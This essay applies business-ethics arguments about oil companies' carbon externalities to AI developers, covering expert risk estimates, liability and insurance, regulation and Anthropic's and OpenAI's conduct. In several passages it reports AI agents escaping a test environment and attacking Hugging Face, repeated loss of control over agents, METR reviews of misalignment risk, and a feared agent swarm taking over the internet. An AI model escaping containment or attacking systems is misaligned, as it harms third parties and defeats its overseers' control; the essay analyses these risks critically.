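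Other writers compare the harms. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of earlier lists of AI risks, reports the view that profit-focused developers may resemble the fossil fuel industry in letting their technology cause widespread externalities. Its examples, such as pollution and misinformation, fall well short of a catastrophe. Gongloff (2025), in *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage*, is also concerned with ordinary pollution. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* goes much further and calls AI "climate change on steroids". AI and climate change could both do irreversible damage to the whole world, but some AI experts describe catastrophes within the next several years. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, writes that governments have spent forty years building climate institutions but have little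 more than a few underfunded safety institutes to deal with a loss of control over AI.

The economic argument appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views. It records the opinion that developers could gain trillions of dollars from AI powerful enough to automate the economy, but would not be liable for the deaths if it escaped control. They therefore have an incentive to rush and to spend too little on safety. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the same race as a coordination failure, much as Heath treats climate change.

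None of these writers relies on Heath's theory of business ethics. The argument below applies his view, and those of his critics, to AI developers, whom they do not discuss in the works described so far.

1. AI developers seek profit by building models that carry a risk of catastrophe.
2. Most of the people who bear this risk are outsiders who never agreed to it.
3. No price, insurance policy or legal liability makes the developers pay for most of it.
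4. The law largely permits them to build the models anyway.
5. An oil company that profits from unpriced emissions acts wrongly if it does no more than obey the law.
6. An AI developer that profits from unpriced risk therefore also acts wrongly if it does no more than obey the law.

The last step assumes that imposing a risk can be wrong in the same way as causing damage, which is plausible in simple cases. If producing a tonne of paper had a 1 in 10 chance of killing $300 worth of fish, instead of always killing $30 worth, the expected harm would be the same and the fishery would have much the same complaint.

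### How large developers think the risk is

Developers themselves supply much of the evidence for the first premise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly" (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). When Anthropic applied to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

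Some of these statements are weaker evidence than others. Amodei's figure covers the whole industry and includes bad outcomes short of extinction. Companies list every risk they can think of in a share offering, partly so that investors can't sue them later. Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of them in Anthropic's filing, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Hubinger's estimate deserves more weight, because he published it while his employer was preparing to sell shares and it was unlikely to help the sale. But he also said that the risk from current models is low.

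Outside reviewers agree with him about current models, though without much confidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they needed Anthropic's permission to publish it.

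METR reached a similar conclusion about the risk from AI that does AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A low risk from current models doesn't refute the first premise, because AI developers are in the business of building more capable ones. If current models are safe mainly because they can't do much, each increase in capability removes some of that protection. Collins argued that an oil company is responsible for its plans and not only for individual barrels, and a developer seems to be responsible for its plans for future models in the same way.

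The concern became less speculative in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

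The second premise needs less defence. Using a chatbot does not mean accepting a chance of being killed by later AI systems, and people who never use AI bear the same risk.

### Who would pay for a catastrophe

A developer that expected to pay in court for all the damage it caused would have a reason to be careful, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so its owners would not want to spend more than that to remove the risk. An article in Lawfare names this "judgment-proof problem" as one of three reasons why developers spend too little on safety. It proposes making developers jointly liable for damage too large for any one of them to pay for, which would give them a reason to watch each other. Even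 joint liability would not cover extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Insurance doesn't fill the gap. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where American law limits what the industry has to pay after an accident. The limit doesn't reduce the harm an accident could cause. Still, reactor operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, and AI developers have no equivalent obligation.

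### What the law requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the kind of internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

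California's main law on catastrophic AI risks, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing these risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the law sets no level of risk at which a company has to stop. Congress has passed no comparable law, and President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to Swenson.

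Existing law may forbid more than these statutes do. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits argue that the defendants are violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

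California's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from companies' unsafe experiments, a cost that comes close to the definition of a negative externality.

For now, the fourth premise is about as secure as the claim that oil companies act lawfully. It is legal for developers to build the models, although a particular attack or false statement may break the law. If the nonprofits win, the premise will fail, but that would hardly help the developers.

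### Doing more than the law requires

Few of the people who run AI companies support Friedman's defence that a company may earn whatever profit the law allows. Amodei argues that developers must improve their models more slowly. He has also committed Anthropic, though no law required it, to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. After the incidents of mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

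It is less clear that AI developers should decide these things by themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race. That is a good objection to letting one company set the pace for everyone but, as with oil, it doesn't apply to a company that only holds back its own product.

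An agreement among AI developers to hold back raises legal problems, as it would among oil companies. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit accusing the developers of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. That is a reason to ask for a law, but it doesn't excuse any company from doing what it can alone.

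### Reducing the risk at the expense of profit

Under an AI version of Heath's internal carbon price, a developer would have to train or release a model only if it was worth its full cost, including the expected harm. Shue's principle against avoidable harm is easier to apply because it requires no such calculation. A developer following it would hold a model back until there was good evidence that it was safe, even if a rival released one first.

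Developers do give up some profit for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead over competitors. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has also told investors that additional safety testing could weaken its competitive position. Yet Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned. METR's review gives his complaint some support. If the risk is low mainly because of limited ability, Anthropic has yet to show that its safety work would be enough for a much more capable model.

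Competition is a better excuse for Anthropic than it was for BP in Washington state, because Anthropic asks for rules that would also bind its rivals. On Heath's terms, competition might excuse Anthropic for moving faster than it would if its rivals were more careful, but it would not excuse a developer that fights such rules.

### Why careful companies build dangerous models

Amodei's own defence is stronger than an appeal to competition. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year later would lead to about 6 million more deaths.

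That calculation also shows why even an optimist might slow down. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 83 million deaths among people alive today. A year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk by as little as a tenth of a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could reduce the risk greatly. So his hopes for medicine are a good argument against abandoning AI, but they don't justify building it as fast as possible, a limitation they share with Epstein's case for fossil fuels.

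The other half of Amodei's case concerns who should build the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can reduce the danger of AI because the danger depends on how companies train and test their models, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts good researchers, and rivals copy the practice to compete for them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes it works best for the company in the lead. He also thinks a pause would be undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, which is a form of the replacement argument. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

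This defence would work if Anthropic made the world safer, but being more careful than its rivals doesn't establish that. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10 percent if Anthropic did not exist. Its safety methods spread and lower the risk by 2 percentage points, but competition from Anthropic makes everyone move faster and raises it by 3. Anthropic would then have increased the risk to 11 percent, even as the most careful company in the industry. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, but says that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy overall. Nobody has measured either effect, and an executive whose company profits from the answer is not well placed to estimate them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the benefits of the company's work at the frontier, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, but outsiders would need to test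 that claim too.

An oil company could make the same kind of argument if it developed cheap carbon capture and gave the technology to its competitors. Few people would object if it stayed in business for that reason, but people would want to see the results before they let it expand production.

### Whether a warning is an excuse

AI developers have a much better record than ExxonMobil of acknowledging in general terms that their products could be dangerous. ExxonMobil ran advertorials that cast doubt on the warming its own scientists had predicted, while the heads of AI companies have said for years that their products might destroy humanity.

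Some critics think these warnings are themselves misleading. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from present harms, and that they base their claims more on films than on facts. The title of The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* summarises a related suspicion, that saying a product could end the world advertises how powerful it is. A company that exaggerated the danger to raise its share price would be deceiving the public, as would one that hid it. But a warning can be true even if it is profitable, and METR's doubts and the attack on Hugging Face are both evidence that the problem is real.

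Even if the warnings are sincere, they don't excuse the risk. A surgeon who explains the dangers of an operation is excused if it goes wrong, because the patient could have refused it. Anthropic's filing gives the most detailed warning to investors, who can likewise refuse to buy the shares. A farmer in Bangladesh can't refuse the risks of the next model. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else.

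Shue excused the first oil companies because they didn't know the danger. OpenAI never had that excuse. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he helped to found the company that December. His statement shows that he knew the danger, and that knowledge counts against him. But warning about the danger doesn't make a developer's conduct worse, because a founder who knew as much and kept quiet would be more to blame.

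Warnings are valuable mainly because they let other people act. Lawmakers need details as well as general warnings, and the developers' record on providing them is more mixed. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control and constant oversight, and then missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it refused to give investigators the details. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI's conduct resembles the oil companies' fairly closely, since it would have been frank about AI in general while giving false reassurance about its own operations.

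Anthropic has been more open, within limits. It gave METR extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That is a respectable reason, particularly if faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger, but the redactions mean the public has to take the conclusions largely on trust. Cotra makes the broader complaint that companies don't state their claims about risk in a form outsiders could clearly verify or refute.

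### Supporting and opposing regulation

Oil companies could be judged by what they did when someone proposed an actual carbon price. The same test works for AI developers, because they have taken positions on several specific measures.

| Measure | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Elon Musk, who ran the developer xAI, supported it. Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. |
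| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. | Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety. |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it. | OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead. |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the three. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and allowed the state to sue them if they didn't. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 became law a year later without the duty of reasonable care.

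OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate the most capable models. There is a good case for one national rule, but Congress had not passed one. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws. When Congress then considered banning state regulation of AI for ten years, without a federal safety law to replace it, Amodei publicly opposed the ban and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A company that rejects the available law in favour of a better one that may never pass is in much the same position as an oil company that praises carbon taxes but opposes every proposal for one.

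AI companies and executives have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't show OpenAI's policy, but they make it harder to believe that the industry is leaving lawmakers free to decide.

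In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast developers could let AI improve itself, and slow the development of the most capable models generally. The proposal goes well beyond anything an oil company has asked for. It would probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, though a company that is ahead may lose less from a slowdown than rivals trying to catch up.

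A draft Anthropic bill that leaked earlier in the autumn was less impressive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he was unsure whether it would be better than no bill. Like the Climate Leadership Council's original carbon tax plan, replacing state law with a federal rule could serve the public if the rule were strict enough. But the nonprofits and the attorney general are suing under California law, and a company that asks Congress to override state law should say whether it wants such suits to continue.

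## How catastrophic AI risk differs from carbon emissions

Every barrel of oil burned does damage, whereas the next AI model will probably not cause a catastrophe. An AI developer might accept all the arguments against oil companies and cite this difference in its own defense, but most of the other differences between the two industries count against the developer. The law professor Gabriel Weil has compared how easily regulators and courts could measure and trace the two kinds of harm. The writers cited do not make the remaining comparisons, which are inferences from the arguments about oil.

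### Measuring the risk

Economists estimate the damage from carbon dioxide using records of past temperatures, harvests and deaths. There are no records of past AI catastrophes, so estimates of that risk are mostly expert opinion. Some of the most careful estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, its panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate depended on how fast AI improves before 2030.

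| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Ten percent of the world's population is about 830 million people, so even a 1 percent chance of that many dying amounts to more than 8 million expected deaths.

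Other estimates are higher, partly because the questions differ. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a similar question before the event, gave an average answer of 50.5 percent, but people who attend such events are not typical. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with $100 billion of damage enough to count as one.

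Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such percentages and that they lend authority to a wild claim. Researchers also seem to worry less about extinction when nobody brings it up. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and existential threats were not their main concern. Both are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. But a developer that goes ahead is also relying on an estimate that no data support, namely that the risk is low enough.

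A more basic difficulty is that a developer needs to know how much its own next model adds to the risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that governments can therefore tax carbon but would struggle to tax AI risk, because nobody can see how much a developer's particular decision contributes to it. Suppose testing a model for another month costs $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The extra month is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, but nobody knows how to tell whether it does.

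The argument from an internal price is weaker against AI developers than against oil companies, because developers have no figure comparable to the social cost of carbon. An oil company can test a new field against a low and a high estimate of that cost, and often gets the same answer from both. Shue's principle against avoidable harm doesn't require such a figure, so it applies to AI about as well as it does to oil. Uncertainty about the risk does little to excuse a developer, which chose to create the risk and has most of the evidence about it.

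### What reducing the risk is worth

Even a rough probability can show whether society is spending far too little on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which US agencies value an average American life. On that figure, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The best amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model it satisfies

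spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of only 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the product of effectiveness, risk and the value of life is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend nearly 2 percent of its income on reducing the risk.

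Jones's main calculation uses more optimistic assumptions about safety work. Spending could remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent, the best annual spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. These results count only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent.

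Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it. If advanced AI is dangerous and money can't make it safer, the obvious alternative is not to build it yet, but Jones assumes that somebody will build it and asks only how much to spend on safety.

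Shulman and Thornley argue on similar grounds in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to guard against catastrophes, even without any special concern for the distant future. Both works are about what a society should spend, not how much an individual developer owes. But Jones adds that the AI labs' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient". If that is right, Heath's justification for exempting companies from everyday morality doesn't apply to competition between AI developers.

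### Who could pay afterwards

An oil company can pay for climate damage while the damage is happening, and the largest ones have earned enough to pay a good part of it. An AI developer couldn't pay for the damage after a catastrophe, because no company can pay out more than it is worth (the judgment-proof problem).

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer worth $1.75 trillion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 billion a year. The developer could pay for at most 1.75 percent of the loss, so its expected loss is only $1.75 billion a year. Liability leaves over 98 percent of the expected harm unpriced, even if the courts work perfectly. The developer also has no financial reason to care whether the loss would be $2 trillion or $100 trillion, since either would ruin it.

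The case against an AI developer is stronger if it could never compensate the victims of a catastrophe. On one lenient reading of Heath's duty, an oil company may emit carbon as long as it compensates the people it harms. A developer that could never pay that compensation can't meet its duty this way, so it has to do more to prevent the harm.

### Damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for part of this risk before any catastrophe happens, as he first set out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes two changes to American law. At present, a victim generally has to prove that the developer was negligent, and a court would not count building the model as negligence. When a driver hits somebody, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil wants developers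 to face strict liability, like people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, who must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a similar model bill. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the company has the evidence about how it designed and trained a model.

Weil's second change concerns punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. That $2 billion would be split among the 100 victims as punitive damages, $20 million each, so that the companies responsible pay for the risk of catastrophe as well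 as the harm they did.

Courts would find such an award hard to accept. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and this award would be 200 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route.

The $2 billion is also too small unless every such use of AI ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion for the companies to face the full expected harm. Weil recognises in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the scheme depends on how common near misses are. In the example of the $1.75 trillion developer, 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe would mean about one a year, and an award of $100 billion each time would cover the expected harm. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be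 $10 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay. The scheme works fully only if there are at least 57 near misses per catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI accident or attack would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. That is 62 times their estimate for a far larger catastrophe under slow AI progress, but only about 12 times their estimate under rapid progress. The comparison is crude, because incidents below this threshold could count as near misses and many accidents above it would not. Still, it suggests that punitive damages may be least effective when AI progress is rapid.

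A commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, worried that companies would learn to prevent small incidents without preventing large ones. Weil accepted that this is a danger, and would allow punitive damages only where the measures that best prevent the small harm also reduce the large risk. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen, which is difficult. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence, since by the time of a trial the system has already failed and people can study how.

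### Compulsory insurance

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect the developer closely and charge more for dangerous practices. Several proposed laws would instead let developers choose and pay private auditors. Weil compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated.

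Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would regulate AI safety well, based on their record with cyberattacks. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. They mostly judged a client's security from questionnaires and set premiums by its revenue or industry, which gave the client little reason to improve. Some of the lawyers they hired after an attack kept the details out of the records in case somebody sued. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to insure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from ordinary business policies because they can't price the risks.

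Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of losses, and that they can charge extra for uncertainty. If a developer can't afford the premium, he thinks it should slow down or change course. This is a good answer for accidents of moderate size, but an insurer can go bankrupt too, so the premium won't reflect the largest risks, as Weil admits. He suggests that the leading developers share liability for those risks and that the government cover part of the rest. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which is more than private insurers could pay.

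Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance also does little without liability, because a company needs no cover for harm it will never have to pay for. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit liability even for disasters that kill 100 people or more. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the protection would apply if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Liability already leaves most of the expected harm unpriced, so a developer that seeks less liability is in a similar position to an oil company that fights a carbon tax.

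### When nobody is richer afterwards

Heath argues that growth will make future people rich enough to absorb much of the damage from warming. This holds for financial losses, because the same loss matters less to a richer person. But the risk of death matters more as people get richer, because they value life more. Jones found this in earlier research, which implies that it may be best for a rich society to slow or even stop a dangerous technology. If AI makes everyone ten times as rich, they will have more to lose from an AI catastrophe.

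Extinction also fails the Kaldor-Hicks standard of efficiency, because it leaves no winners who could compensate the losers. Broome's plan to pay for emissions cuts by leaving less capital to future generations would not work either, because nobody would be left to inherit the capital.

Heath's argument could still hold for the survivors of an AI catastrophe if humanity recovered. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, and many of the survivors ended up with higher wages. Similarly, people in 2100 could be richer than people today even after an AI disaster that killed hundreds of millions. But the argument would not hold for the victims, just as it does not hold for a family in the Sahel whose land has dried out.

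A developer could answer that the compensation comes in advance, because everyone who bears the risk also gets a chance of great wealth and a longer life. In 2024, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his finding that the growth is worth the risk only if people still value extra income once they are very rich, or if they expect AI to greatly lengthen their lives.

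A simpler calculation shows why. If a life with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about 4.5 times an average American's annual consumption. Suppose that AI would instantly multiply everyone's income by ten, and that each doubling of income adds equally to wellbeing (log utility). On this scale, a year of life is then worth 4.5 without AI and 6.8 with it, so a selfish person should accept up to a 34 percent risk of death (1 − 4.5/6.8). But in his 2025 model, Jones assumes that extra income loses its value much faster. No income, however large, could then raise the 4.5 above 5.5, and the most anyone should accept is an 18 percent risk. If AI instead doubled the years people had left, a person who cared only about their expected years of life would accept a 50 percent risk.

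These figures show how sensitive the answer is, and other models give far lower figures. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, but still concludes that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. Almost all expert estimates of extinction risk quoted in the debate are higher.

Even if the trade is good on average, it matters who gets to accept it. An elderly billionaire with an incurable disease might take a 10 percent risk for a chance of a cure. A healthy child in Bangladesh has more years to lose and will probably get a smaller share of the wealth. When a loss would be permanent, the case against the developer is therefore stronger than the case against the oil company, because the developer can't use Heath's best reply to climate ethicists.

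### A few developers instead of billions of users

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, and it takes 166 producers to account for about four-fifths of the emissions, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours.

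The developer can't shift much of the responsibility to its customers either. Petrol does most of its damage when a driver burns it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. In that respect an AI developer resembles the power company RWE, which burned the coal itself. If a criminal used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer and the criminal would share responsibility more like oil companies and drivers do, although the developer decides what help its model gives.

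Weil expects harm from AI to be easier to trace to a particular company than a flood is to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. He mentions one important exception: if a company publishes a model's details and this helps other developers catch up, the leading developers may rush out something dangerous in response. No court would hold the company that published the details liable for that, even though it added to the risk.

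### Whether a careful developer makes the world safer

Applied to AI, the replacement argument is that if one developer stops, others will build the same models anyway. The argument is partly right for oil, because a customer who has bought one company's barrel doesn't need another's. But AI models don't replace each other this way. If a leading developer builds a dangerous model and a rival builds another six months later, the world is exposed to both.

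Suppose the leader's model carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and the rival's 3 percent, and that the two risks are independent. If the leader stops, the total risk is 3 percent. If the leader goes ahead, the total depends on how much its example and safety research lower the rival's risk.

| Effect of the leader on its rival | Risk if the leader builds | Risk if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
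| None | 4.9% | 3% |
| Cuts the rival's risk to 2% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Cuts the rival's risk to 0.5% | 2.5% | 3% |

So a careful developer makes the world safer only if it removes more risk from other companies' models than its own models add. In this example, it would have to cut the rival's risk by about two-thirds, or by more if its competition made the rival hurry.

The argument is much stronger if only the first very powerful model matters, perhaps because its owner could use it to defend everyone against later ones. In that case the risk is 2 percent if the careful company builds it first and 3 percent if the careless one does, so the careful company should try to be first. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and a company that used its model to prevent others from building theirs would hold an alarming amount of power.

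Anthropic relied on a version of the replacement argument when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The revised policy says that a company that paused alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. In a later version, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

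A company that stopped making its models more capable could still study the ones it has. Some safety research needs the most capable models, so the worry about losing the ability to do research is reasonable. The pause would delay the most dangerous models by at least the length of the company's lead, because its rivals would take time to catch up. The oil market has no equivalent delay, because another producer may already have a barrel to sell.

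A leading developer also influences the others, as its own defence requires. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI expresses concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Companies that would copy a weaker commitment might also copy a stronger one. BP's big American rivals ignored its promise to cut oil output, whereas other AI companies quickly followed Amodei in calling for a slowdown. Calling for a slowdown is easier than delaying work, however, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

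In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Even if that is true, restraint by one company can still help. Cutting the total risk from 4.9 to 3 percent is worth a great deal, although 3 percent is still far too high.

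Overall, the small number of AI developers strengthens the case against each of them. An oil company can show that other producers would replace part of what it withdraws, but an AI developer has to show that its presence makes its competitors safer, which is much harder to prove.

### Sharing the danger

Oil executives can expect to avoid most of the harm from climate change, because they are rich and many of them will die before the worst of it. AI executives and their children would die with everyone else in an extinction. This gives AI executives a personal reason to avoid the risk, but it doesn't guarantee that they would run it only if it were worth taking.

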